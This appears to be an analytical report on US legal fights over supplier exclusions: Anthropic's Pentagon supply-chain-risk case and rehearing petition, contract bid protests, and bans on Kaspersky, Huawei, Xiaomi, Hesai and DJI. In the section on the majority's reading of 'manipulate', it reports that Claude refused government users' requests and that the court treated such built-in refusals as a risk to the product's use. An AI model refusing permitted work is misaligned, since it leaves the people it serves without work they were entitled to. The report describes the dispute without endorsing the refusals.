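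Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the opinion, reports that the March 6 order required the removal of Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. That period ended on September 2, 23 days before the ruling.

It is unclear how much of Claude was still on Pentagon systems by then. In April the panel wrote that the Pentagon had canceled its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing the model, but some offices may have missed the deadline. Officials had also been talking to Anthropic about using Mythos, so the Pentagon had not entirely given up on the company's technology. A victory on September 25 would have ended the exclusion, but it would not have revived the canceled contracts or required the Pentagon to reinstall a model it had spent six months replacing.

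### The argument over "manipulate"

Most of the September ruling depended on the statute's definition of supply chain risk. That definition covers the danger that anyone might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product in order to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its use. Nobody had shown that Anthropic sabotaged Claude or took data from the Pentagon, so the government's case relied on the broadest words in the first list, "otherwise manipulate."

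In the majority opinion, which Rao joined, Katsas used the dictionary meanings of "manipulate" ("to skillfully arrange, operate, or control") and "deny" ("to decline to grant or allow"), according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product and denies some of its uses. Katsas did not doubt that the company had "noble intentions", but he wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

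The D.C. Circuit majority then found "ample support" for the Pentagon's claim of such a risk. Claude had refused government users' requests more than once, and Anthropic openly built restrictions into the model. The judges also gave weight to a dispute over the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny recounts media reports in the case file that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about the use of its technology in the operation. Michael wrote that the exchange made officials doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding.

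Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote switch to disable Claude. Katsas answered that the company shapes every new version through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". That answer concerns what Anthropic might do to the next model rather than what it could do to an installed one. Lin had considered the same possibility and found it unproven. The majority required less proof of the risk, and CCIA quotes it as calling for "more deference" to national-security assessments.

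The majority was similarly lenient about milder measures Hegseth could have taken, such as banning Claude only from weapons systems or continuing to use it for office work. Katsas held that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use by every major contractor and could choose "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense.

Henderson thought the majority had misread the definition. A general word at the end of a list usually takes some of its meaning from the words before it, and "sabotage" and "maliciously" both describe hostile conduct. She concluded that "manipulate" covers only intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had put its restrictions in the contract, and she did not believe Congress meant the Act to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's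 demands or risk the same designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she thought Anthropic fit the definition, but the quotations from her dissent show the opposite.

The text partly supports each side. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, and extracting data can be harmful whatever the motive, which supports Katsas. But his reading covers much ordinary software. Suppose a company sells the army software that stops a drone from flying above 400 feet, and says so on the first page of the manual. The company controls how the product works and declines to allow some uses, so it would meet the majority's definition. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. The need for those findings is now such a company's main protection, and the majority reviewed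 them leniently.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when the record of Congress's debates pointed to different threats. Henderson also used that record and concluded that Congress had "nefarious actors" in mind. The record is useful evidence of the problem that prompted the Act, though Congress sometimes writes a rule broader than the problem it set out to address.

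### Notice after the exclusion

The procedural claim shows most clearly how delay changed the case. Anthropic argued that there had been no emergency, so the Pentagon should have given it notice and a chance to respond before excluding it. The majority held that any mistake was harmless because Anthropic had "already mounted a failed challenge" and could no longer show that an earlier hearing would have helped. The Pentagon had sent a supplementary notice with its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and on June 3 Hegseth had refused to change his mind.

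This reasoning disadvantages a supplier that fails to get a stay. On March 9 Anthropic could complain that nobody had heard its side. By September the Pentagon had heard and rejected it, and the court treated that as correcting the earlier failure. But an official who has already announced an exclusion, canceled the contracts and defended the decision in two courts has much more to lose by changing his mind than one who is still deciding. Still, courts often ask whether a procedural mistake affected the result, and Hegseth's refusal is some evidence that it did not. An order requiring him to start over with proper notice might have led to the same exclusion a few months later.

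The majority also rejected the due process claim. It held that the need to move quickly allowed the Pentagon to provide a hearing afterwards, as long as the hearing was fair. Lin had accepted that principle for real emergencies but found no emergency. Katsas and Rao gave the Pentagon's claim of urgency much more credit.

### Why the two courts disagreed

The rulings differ partly because they applied different statutes. Under § 3252, which Lin applied, the risk must come from an "adversary" who might sabotage or "subvert" a system. The 2018 Act refers to "any person" and uses the looser word "manipulate". The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, so a company could lawfully be a supply chain risk under one statute and not the other.

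That does not explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution. Both had to decide whether Hegseth was punishing Anthropic for its speech. He had made the two designations on the same day, after the same negotiations and largely based on the same memo. Lin found that Hegseth's own words showed retaliation. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company because it refused a contract term.

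The courts were also reviewing different actions. Lin also reviewed the President's order and the contractor ban, which was the strongest sign of punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from Pentagon work, which on its own looks more like a customer refusing a product. Its record also included the hearing Anthropic received after March. Still, its judges knew about Hegseth's public attacks and could have drawn Lin's conclusion from them.

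If Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's term and kept criticizing the government's AI policy, it would probably have kept its contract, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view of the motive. If it had refused the term quietly, the Pentagon would probably have ended the contract but might well not have branded the company a security risk, which supports Lin's view. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but it does not fully explain why officials chose such a severe measure when they could have ended the contract in the ordinary way. The D.C. Circuit explained the severity by finding a genuine security risk, but that finding rested heavily on deference.

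Henderson dissented only on the meaning of the statute, so no judge on the panel endorsed Anthropic's constitutional claims. Fifteen outside briefs backed the company, including one from former service secretaries and retired senior officers and another from 149 former judges, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The retired officers' views could carry only limited weight because courts defer on national security to the officials currently responsible for the decision.

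### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider, or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the majority's reading of the Act gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes the same concern, that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

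Anthropic also objects that the majority excused the missing notice. The D.C. Circuit held in 2001 that the State Department had to warn an organization before designating it a foreign terrorist group, unless the department could show a specific need not to. According to the petition, an American company with a long record of government work now gets less protection than such groups. On free speech, Anthropic argues that the majority overlooked Hegseth's attacks on the company's "ideology" and that Lin had found direct evidence of retaliation in the parallel case.

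The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, since the court turns down nearly all such requests, but the split vote and the lack of earlier rulings on the Act make this request more likely to succeed than most.

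Even a grant would not immediately help Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's rules, a grant would normally cancel the panel's judgment, but the exclusion had been in force for more than six months before that judgment and would stay in force without it. To get relief before a new ruling, Anthropic would have to ask for a stay again, and the full court might then have to decide whether the Act allows one.

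## Contract protests and the automatic pause: Palantir, JEDI and Percipient

In both of its lawsuits Anthropic had to persuade judges to suspend the government's decision, and in Washington it failed. A company that loses the competition for a federal contract can often get a suspension without persuading anyone. If it protests to GAO within days of the award, the agency must normally stop work on the contract until GAO decides. Congress created this automatic pause in the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, because agencies often let the winner get so far with the work that a successful protest changed nothing. (Many European agencies have to wait before they sign the contract in the first place.)

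### Five days to stop a contract

A losing bidder usually begins by asking for a debriefing, in which the agency explains how it scored the company's proposal. The company must then meet both the 10-day limit for the protest and a separate deadline for the pause. To trigger the pause, GAO must notify the agency of the protest within 10 days of the award or within five days of the date the agency offered for a required debriefing, whichever is later. GAO has a day to send that notice, so a company that files on the last afternoon may get its protest heard but not the pause.

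A protest filed before the award works a little differently. The agency can keep evaluating proposals, but it cannot award the contract.

An agency can override the pause if a senior procurement official finds in writing that urgent and compelling circumstances do not allow the agency to wait. After an award, the official can also justify an override by finding that it is in the best interests of the United States, which is a looser standard. GAO does not review overrides, but the protester can challenge one in the Court of Federal Claims. Judges there have often asked whether the agency could have met its needs another way for three months, such as by extending the old contract.

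A company that takes its protest straight to that court has to ask for an injunction, though the Justice Department often agrees to hold off for a while so that the judge can decide the whole case at once. A company can still sue after losing at GAO, but by then the pause has ended.

Missing the window can make a good protest worthless, as happened to ATP Gov, which bid to supply the Air Force with portable satellite terminals. The Air Force required bidders' terminals to already have a military certification. ATP offered a certified model for about $300 million, but the Air Force chose iGov Technologies, whose $180 million terminal still needed changes and a new certification. GAO upheld ATP's protest on December 12, 2024, and recommended that the Air Force either reevaluate the bids under its own rules or change the rules and let everyone bid again.

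But ATP had not filed within five days of its debriefing, so iGov had been working throughout the protest. More than a month after the decision, the Air Force asked GAO for a cheaper remedy, and GAO rejected the request as late. The Air Force then refused to reopen the competition, citing the cost of ending iGov's contract and delays that it said would harm national security. GAO (2025) told Congress that the Air Force had increased those costs by letting the work continue, and that ATP had been left with "no effective relief". It suggested that Congress pass a special bill to reimburse ATP for the cost of preparing its bid. The Air Force may also have missed out on a more capable terminal, which ATP said it would have offered if it had known that certification could wait.

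### How often protests succeed

The Air Force was the only agency that refused a GAO recommendation in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. Outright wins are rare, though, as GAO's figures for five years show:

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Protests sustained | Sustain rate | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,897 | 85 | 15% | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 59 | 13% | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 188 | 31% | 57% |
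| 2024 | 1,803 | 61 | 16% | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 53 | 14% | 52% |

The sustain rate covers only the protests that GAO decides on the merits, which numbered 380 in 2025. The effectiveness rate also counts cases in which the agency agreed to some relief without a GAO decision on the merits. Covington's *GAO’s Annual Bid Protest Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), a law firm's summary, treats the two rates as separate measures. GAO closed 1,737 cases in 2025, so an effectiveness rate of 52 percent means that roughly 900 ended with some relief for the protester. GAO ordered that relief in only 53 of them.

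Those 850 or so concessions are hard to interpret, partly because agencies do not have to tell GAO why they made them. An official may have found a serious mistake, or may have thought a new evaluation would take less time than defending the old one. The agency can also evaluate the bids again and choose the same winner. The effectiveness rate therefore overstates how often protests change what the government buys, and the sustain rate leaves out most of the protests that do.

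GAO reported on November 23, 2026, that it had decided every protest in fiscal year 2026 within its 100-day deadline, and that no agency had refused a recommendation. The 100 days exclude the government shutdown of October 1 to November 12, 2025. GAO stopped work on 249 active cases during the shutdown and extended their deadlines by up to 43 days, so a company with a contract on hold could have waited almost five months.

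### Palantir and the Army's intelligence software

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the next version of the Distributed Common Ground System, software that soldiers use to combine and analyze intelligence. Palantir already sold a product that it believed could do much of the job, but it couldn't just offer that product because the Army was asking for a contractor to build a new system.

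Palantir relied on a 1994 statute that requires agencies to buy commercial products "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress passed it after concluding that agencies wasted years and large sums developing things they could have bought. GAO rejected Palantir's protest in May 2016, and the company sued in the Court of Federal Claims at the end of June. Four months later Judge Marian Blank Horn ruled that the Army had not properly examined whether a commercial product could meet its needs, and barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had. The Federal Circuit upheld her decision in September 2018.

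The Army then tested commercial products in the field and bought Palantir's, according to Clement, Hume and Kaplan's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which they wrote for another AI company that wanted to use the same statute. The petition places these events after the appeal, but the Army had picked Palantir and Raytheon for the trial in March 2018, six months before the Federal Circuit ruled. The 2016 order therefore probably prompted the trial. Palantir won the competition in March 2019. The lawsuit may not have been the only cause, since members of Congress had been urging the Army for years to try Palantir's software.

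Horn's order was also unusually easy to obey. She told the Army only to look at the market first, not to buy from Palantir. The Army had not awarded a contract, so it had no contractor to compensate and no new system to remove, and its soldiers could keep using the existing version. Most protests that follow an award are more complicated.

### JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) was a plan to give the whole Pentagon a common cloud computing system, including for secret data and AI. The contract was worth up to $10 billion over ten years, and the Pentagon wanted a single supplier. Oracle protested the single-supplier plan before the award and lost, first at GAO and then in the Court of Federal Claims. On October 25, 2019, the Pentagon chose Microsoft over Amazon.

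Amazon sued on November 22. It argued that officials had made several errors in scoring the bids under pressure from President Trump, who had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Amazon had not protested to GAO, so there was no automatic pause, but the Pentagon agreed not to start the main work until February 11, 2020. As that date approached, Amazon asked for an injunction. Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith granted it on February 13, 83 days after Amazon sued and 111 days after the award. She required Amazon to post $42 million in security, while Anthropic had to post $100 in its case.

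Her reasons concerned Microsoft's bid, not the President. Bidders had to price several hypothetical tasks, and for one of them Microsoft had apparently priced storage that did not meet the Pentagon's requirements. She found that Amazon was likely to prove that the Pentagon should have noticed this, and that the mistake could have affected the result.

The Pentagon asked the judge to send the decision back so that it could correct the problem. It spent several months on a new evaluation and announced in September 2020 that Microsoft had won again. The injunction stayed in place. In April 2021 the judge refused to dismiss Amazon's claims about political interference, so the case could continue for a long time and Amazon might get to question senior officials. On July 6 the Pentagon canceled the contract, saying that its needs and the cloud market had changed.

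Amazon got what it needed from the lawsuit because the court acted before Microsoft had built the system or the Pentagon had moved its data, so there was still work to compete for. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided JEDI's replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Leaving any one of them will probably be easier for the Pentagon than leaving Microsoft would have been after ten years.

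The case achieved much less as oversight. No court ever ruled on the serious accusation, that a president had steered a defense contract away from a company he disliked. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found no evidence that the White House had influenced the officials who chose Microsoft, but the White House had limited what witnesses could say. The error that the judge did identify concerned storage prices, and Microsoft won again after the Pentagon corrected it.

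The replacement contracts came more than three years after the original award. In the meantime, the military branches bought cloud services under their own contracts, but the Pentagon still lacked the shared system it had called urgent. The Pentagon caused some of this delay itself. It could have divided the work among several suppliers in February 2020, as it eventually did, but instead spent almost 17 months under the injunction defending its plan to use one. A GAO protest would have paused the contract for at most 100 days, though Amazon could still have gone to court afterwards.

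### Percipient and the supplier who cannot sue

Palantir and Amazon could sue because they were bidders or wanted to bid. Many AI developers, including the California company Percipient.ai, sell a component and never bid for the whole contract. Percipient.ai's case lasted as long as some contracts do.

In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and other imagery for the Pentagon, invited bids for a project called SAFFIRE. It wanted a large repository for its data and computer vision, meaning AI that interprets images. Percipient had a computer vision product, Mirage, but did not bid because it could not build the repository. It also had no reason to protest the terms of the competition, because they required the winner to use commercial products wherever practicable and an NGA analyst had said that the project might incorporate Mirage.

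NGA gave the contract to CACI, a large defense contractor, in January 2021. Percipient and the government disagree about what happened over the next two years. Percipient said NGA's own assessment found that Mirage met the agency's requirements, but that CACI never did the market research the 1994 statute requires and set out to develop its own system. The Department of Justice replied in its *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) that CACI had evaluated Mirage and found it inferior to what NGA was already using. No court has resolved the dispute, because the case never got beyond the question of whether Percipient could sue.

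That question took three years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | NGA awards the contract to CACI |
| January 9, 2023 | Percipient sues in the Court of Federal Claims |
| April 7, 2023 | The judge lets the case go ahead |
| May 17, 2023 | The same judge dismisses it after reconsidering |
| June 7, 2024 | A divided Federal Circuit panel revives it |
| November 22, 2024 | The full Federal Circuit cancels that ruling and takes the case |
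| August 28, 2025 | The full court dismisses it, 7–4 |
| January 12, 2026 | The Supreme Court declines to hear it |
| January 30, 2026 | CACI's order for computer vision is due to expire |

The last court decision, recorded in SCOTUSblog's *Percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States*, came 18 days before the disputed work ended. Even if the Supreme Court had taken the case and ruled for Percipient, the company would have won only the right to start its lawsuit, over an order that had expired. Percipient caused part of the delay by suing two years after the award, having spent that time trying to get NGA and CACI to look at its product.

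The statute lets an "interested party" object to the terms of a competition, to an award, or to "any alleged violation of statute or regulation in connection with a procurement". Percipient relied only on the third. The majority kept the bidders-only rule for all three, because Congress took the phrase "interested party" from the 1984 Act, where it meant bidders, and because a phrase that appears once in a sentence can't mean different things for different complaints. Judge Kara Stoll and three colleagues disagreed, arguing that the phrase always means someone with a direct economic interest in what is being challenged. On that reading, when an agency breaks a rule about buying components, the interested party is the company that sells the component.

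Stoll's reading fits the words well. Clement, Hume and Kaplan added that the definition in the 1984 Act was never meant for such a broad category of complaint, because GAO could hear only protests about competitions and awards. The history gives this argument less support than it seems to, because, as the Department of Justice pointed out, the same Act set up a separate board to hear protests about computer purchases. Congress opened that board only to bidders, even though it could review any decision by a contracting officer that allegedly broke the law.

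Judge Raymond Clevenger, who dissented from the panel's 2024 ruling, warned that thousands of subcontractors could sue over contracts already under way, according to Blank Rome's *Federal Circuit Clarifies “Interested Party” Status in Percipient.ai v. United States*. His fear is reasonable, because a large defense system has hundreds of components, each with disappointed sellers. But the duty to consider commercial components begins only after the main award. By then, the winner is unlikely to sue over its own failure to consider other companies' products, and the losing bidders have little reason to sue. If component sellers can't sue either, enforcement is left to Congress and the agency accused of neglecting the duty.

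A developer in Percipient's position can try to form a joint venture that bids for the whole contract. For a small company with one good product, this may mean finding a partner willing to build a national data repository.

### Buying AI without a competition to protest

The protest system is designed for purchases in which an agency invites bids and picks a winner, but much of the government's recent AI buying has not followed that process.

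The most important alternative for the Pentagon is the other transaction agreement, a type of deal that Congress created for research and prototypes and exempted from most procurement law. GAO reviews only whether the agency was entitled to use this type of agreement, not which company it chose. Judges on the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about the extent of their own power to review these agreements. If the prototype succeeds and the original selection was competitive, the Pentagon can move to full production with the same company without inviting other bids.

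The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were prototype deals of this type. A rival that thinks its model is better can't get an automatic pause by arguing that officials misjudged the four companies. It would have had to object before the Pentagon chose them, on the ground that the work was not really a prototype.

Such an objection can succeed. In 2018 GAO upheld Oracle's protest against a production agreement with REAN Cloud for cloud computing, which the Pentagon had first valued at up to $950 million and then cut to $65 million. GAO found that the earlier prototype agreement had not provided for a production agreement to follow. The Pentagon dropped the deal. But an agency can avoid this paperwork mistake by adding a sentence to the prototype agreement.

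Agencies can also order AI under existing contracts. They often choose a group of suppliers for a broad contract lasting several years, then place orders as needs arise. Congress bars protests against most of these orders. A company can protest if the order goes beyond the scope, length or maximum value of the original contract. Otherwise, the order must be worth more than $10 million at a civilian agency or $35 million at the Pentagon, and only GAO can hear the case. A $30 million order for AI software under an existing Pentagon contract therefore normally can't be protested. GAO still handles many disputes over orders of this kind, which accounted for 359 of the cases it closed in 2025.

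The cheapest purchases may be the hardest to contest. In August 2025 the General Services Administration announced that federal agencies could buy a year of ChatGPT or Claude for $1 per agency, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. These prices are far below the threshold at which an agency must hold a competition, so there are no losing bidders. It is also generally legal for federal contractors to sell below cost. A competitor might argue that the government had in effect chosen its AI suppliers without asking for bids, but it would struggle to show what contract it had lost.

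Any competition will come when the discount ends. By then, an agency's 9,000 employees might have spent a year writing reports with one company's model and building small tools around it. When the company asks for $3 million to renew, a rival can finally bid, but its product must be good enough to justify retraining everyone. The agency made the decision that mattered when it accepted the $1 offer, and no court could have usefully reviewed it.

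Exclusions on supply chain grounds, like the ones the Pentagon used against Anthropic, can also be shielded from protest.

### The complaint about delay

Defense officials and some contractors say that protests hold up technology that soldiers need, and that companies file them for tactical reasons. A supplier that has just lost its contract does have an incentive to protest, because the agency often pays it to continue while the new contract is on hold, which can bring it several more months of revenue.

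The number of protests gives this complaint little support. Bleicher, Broder and colleagues (2025) note in *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* that filings at GAO have fallen by 39 percent since 2016, and they attribute the jump in 2023 to protests over a single large procurement. *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), an opinion piece in Washington Technology by lawyers at Covington, argues that the steady effectiveness rate means most protesters have legitimate concerns. Covington works for government contractors, and its lawyers infer a lot from concessions that agencies never explain, but a rate of about half makes it hard to argue that protests are mostly frivolous.

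Other figures make the decline less impressive. Covington itself suggests that filings fell in 2025 because the government awarded far fewer contracts that year. SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* found that protests fell at GAO but rose in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no 100-day limit. GAO's totals also count a protest over office cleaning the same as one over JEDI. Most protests do end quickly, but the complaint about defense technology concerns a few very large contracts that companies have strong reasons to keep fighting over, and the yearly totals show almost nothing about those.

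Congress has responded by gradually narrowing the protest system. The defense authorization act for 2025 raised the threshold for protesting Pentagon orders from $25 million to $35 million. Congress also used the act to ask GAO for proposals on making unsuccessful protesters pay. According to Washington Technology, the act for 2026 contains a "loser pays" provision aimed at existing suppliers whose baseless protests keep them in work. Targeting those suppliers is better than targeting all protesters, because a small company with a plausible case might not protest if it risked paying the government's costs.

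The executive branch has made a bigger change by moving purchases out of the system. In March 2025 Hegseth told the Pentagon to buy software mainly through other transaction agreements and a similar fast procedure for commercial products. In April President Trump signed two orders favoring commercial products, one of which told agencies to follow more strictly the 1994 statute that Palantir had used. But that same year, the government's lawyers persuaded the Federal Circuit that Percipient could not enforce that statute.

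## Foreign suppliers shut out: Kaspersky, Huawei, Xiaomi, Hesai and DJI

Before the Pentagon used its supply chain powers against Anthropic, the suppliers that the US government shut out as security risks were mostly Russian or Chinese. Several sued, with different results. Kaspersky and Huawei lost, and no court suspended the bans against them. Xiaomi won an injunction three days before its ban was due to start. Hesai won its appeal in August 2026 but stayed on the list it had challenged.

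### Kaspersky: an agency's order, then a law

In 2017 Kaspersky Lab, based in Moscow, was one of the world's four largest cybersecurity companies, and American agencies used its antivirus software. That September the Department of Homeland Security directed most agencies to start removing Kaspersky's products within 90 days.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), an official gave Congress three reasons for concern about Kaspersky's software: some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, Russian law let the intelligence services demand the company's help and intercept its traffic, and antivirus software has deep access to every computer it protects. None of these reasons depended on Kaspersky having done anything wrong. An expert told a House subcommittee that Russia could get into federal computers through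 the software without the company's cooperation.

The directive gave Kaspersky about two months to respond before a final decision in December. In a court brief, Kaspersky Lab later called that decision "a foregone conclusion". Meanwhile Congress had put its own ban into the annual defense authorization act, which President Trump signed on December 12. The ban prohibited all federal agencies from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or service from October 1, 2018.

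Kaspersky sued on December 18 but challenged only the directive. The government replied that the company lacked standing because the statute would still shut it out even if it won. The statute was also broader than the directive. It covered all of Kaspersky's products and had no exceptions for Pentagon and intelligence systems, as the law firm Venable (2018) noted. Kaspersky filed a second suit, over the statute, in February 2018, only after the government had raised the standing problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security* (2018).

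From then on, winning the first suit would help Kaspersky only if it also won the second. An order against the directive could have let agencies buy Kaspersky's software until October, but few would have installed a program they had to remove within months. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed both suits on May 30, 2018, and the D.C. Circuit affirmed on November 30.

Kaspersky also lost its most promising arguments when Congress passed its own ban. Kaspersky could have challenged the department's evidence and reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act, but that Act does not apply to Congress, which can pass a law without a hearing or an explanation. Kaspersky therefore had to show that the ban violated the Constitution.

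### Protection or punishment

The company argued that the ban was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without trial. England's Parliament once used such laws to sentence people to death. The US Constitution forbids them, and courts have extended the prohibition to lesser penalties. In 1946 the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped the pay of three named federal employees whom Congress suspected of communist subversion. Courts have not settled whether the prohibition protects companies, but the government did not dispute that it does, and the D.C. Circuit assumed so.

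The ban plainly singled out Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment. Judges ask whether the burden resembles historical punishments, whether the law reasonably serves some other purpose, and whether the legislative record shows an intent to punish. The second question usually matters most. Congress does not have to choose the mildest measure that would work. But judges become suspicious when the burden is so excessive, or so oddly singles out one party among many like it, that the official purpose looks like a "smokescreen".

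In its complaint, Kaspersky Lab stressed that Homeland Security officials had admitted they had no conclusive evidence that the company had ever helped anyone breach a government system. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless held that Congress was protecting federal computers. Bloomberg Law reported that the judges saw the ban as a reasonable response to a security weakness.

Congress was acting as a buyer deciding whether to trust security software from a company that Russian intelligence can compel to help, so proof of a past breach mattered much less than it would have if the ban were a punishment. The same section of the act also ordered a wider review of suspect products, which makes the ban look less vindictive. Still, this approach gives a company almost no chance to show that Congress got its facts wrong. Kaspersky's suit over the statute ended before either side could present evidence.

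Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, also lost its challenge. Section 889 of the next year's defense authorization act barred agencies from buying its equipment and, in a second stage, from contracting with companies that used it. Huawei sued in Texas in March 2019, arguing, as Kaspersky had, that the law was a bill of attainder. In *Huawei v. United States* (2020), Judge Amos Mazzant followed the reasoning in Kaspersky's case and ruled for the government. He ruled six months before the second stage took effect, early enough to block it if Huawei's claim had succeeded.

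### Xiaomi and the two-page memo

The decision against Xiaomi came from the Pentagon, which does have to give reasons. A 1998 statute required the Pentagon to list "Communist Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, but the Pentagon didn't publish its first list until June 2020. In November 2020, President Trump banned Americans from investing in the listed companies. On January 14, 2021, six days before Trump left office, the Pentagon added Xiaomi, the world's third-largest smartphone maker, to the list.

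The investment ban began 60 days after a listing, according to *US Court Blocks Trump-Era Designation* (2021) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, so Xiaomi had until March 15. It sued on January 29 and asked for an injunction on February 17.

The Pentagon gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued, when it produced a two-page memo. The memo misquoted the statute, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021). The misquoted version required only that a company be affiliated with China's defense industry, while the actual text required it to be owned or controlled by an entity with such an affiliation.

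The memo then cited two facts from Xiaomi's annual report. China's industry ministry had named the chief executive, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics", and Xiaomi planned to invest in AI and 5G. The Pentagon considered both technologies essential to modern warfare, but almost any large phone maker would have had similar plans in 2021. The memo concluded that Xiaomi met the criteria, without explaining how either fact connected the company to the Chinese military.

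In court, the government argued that companies could count as "affiliated" if they had a "common purpose" or "shared characteristics". Under that definition, the Pentagon could have listed much of Chinese industry. Judge Rudolph Contreras accepted that he owed the Pentagon extra deference on national security, but he found its explanation inadequate and ruled that the statute did not cover Xiaomi.

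Contreras granted the injunction on Friday, March 12, 57 days after the listing. The ban was due to begin when the markets opened on Monday. On Sunday the Treasury confirmed that Americans could continue trading Xiaomi's shares, according to *OFAC FAQs Confirm the Suspension of the Restrictions on Xiaomi's Securities*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. In May the Pentagon agreed to drop the designation, and Contreras vacated it. He also granted a similar injunction that month to Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, again days before the ban on investing in it was due to begin.

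### A broader list with heavier consequences

Xiaomi won under the old statute. By then Congress had passed a replacement, section 1260H of the defense authorization act for 2021, which covers more kinds of connection to the Chinese state. In December 2024 Congress broadened the definition again, so that a "close formal or informal association" with certain Chinese ministries or the military is now enough to put a company on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon must update the list every year and, since that amendment, publish a reason for each entry.

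The new list began as little more than a public warning. Congress has since attached restrictions to it. The most important one bars the Pentagon from contracting with listed companies starting June 30, 2026. Homeland Security has a similar ban, and the Energy Department cannot give listed companies certain grants and loans.

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added 65 entities to its list and removed 10, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The additions include Alibaba and Baidu, which both develop AI models, as well as robotics and semiconductor companies, according to a note from another law firm, Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The next day, The National's *Chinese tech giants push back against US military designations* (2026) reported that some of the newly listed companies had threatened to sue.

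### Hesai, DJI and the right to a warning

Hesai makes lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars measure distances. The Pentagon listed it on January 31, 2024, and Hesai sued in May. That summer the Financial Times reported that government lawyers did not expect to win and that the Pentagon would remove the company from the list, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief*. The Pentagon withdrew the listing on October 15 but issued a new one the same day with additional reasons and evidence.

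Hesai amended its suit to challenge the second listing and lost in July 2025. Judge Paul Friedman held that a company can belong on the list without supplying China's defense industry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025).

On August 18, 2026, the D.C. Circuit's *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) reversed that decision because the Pentagon had given Hesai no warning. Damage to a company's reputation entitles it to a hearing only if the government also takes away a legal right. The rule comes from a 1971 case in which a police chief posted notices in liquor stores forbidding sales to a named woman. The notices shamed her and stopped her from buying alcohol. Hesai likewise received a damaging label and lost the right to compete for Pentagon contracts. The court held that the Pentagon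 should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision.

The government objected that companies could hide their ownership or move assets if warned. That could happen, but the Pentagon did not explain how Hesai, a publicly traded company already on the list, would do it. The government also argued that any mistake was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. The judges replied that they could not assume a response would have made no difference.

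Five weeks later, a different panel of the same court excused the lack of warning in Anthropic's case, so the Chinese company got stronger protection than the American one. That difference gives Anthropic a useful argument for a rehearing.

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, lost on the same constitutional point four days before Hesai won. The Pentagon first listed DJI in October 2022. The company asked to be removed but did not sue until October 2024, after a second listing. The Pentagon listed it again in January 2025, and a district judge upheld that decision in September.

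Judge Bradley Garcia wrote both appeal rulings. In the D.C. Circuit case *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), DJI relied on a different version of the reputation rule, which requires a label so damaging that it largely shuts a company out of its business. That was nearly impossible for DJI to prove because it had, by one estimate, 90 percent of the global consumer drone market. DJI mentioned the Pentagon contract ban but did not make it a separate argument, so Garcia held that DJI had forfeited the point that won Hesai's case.

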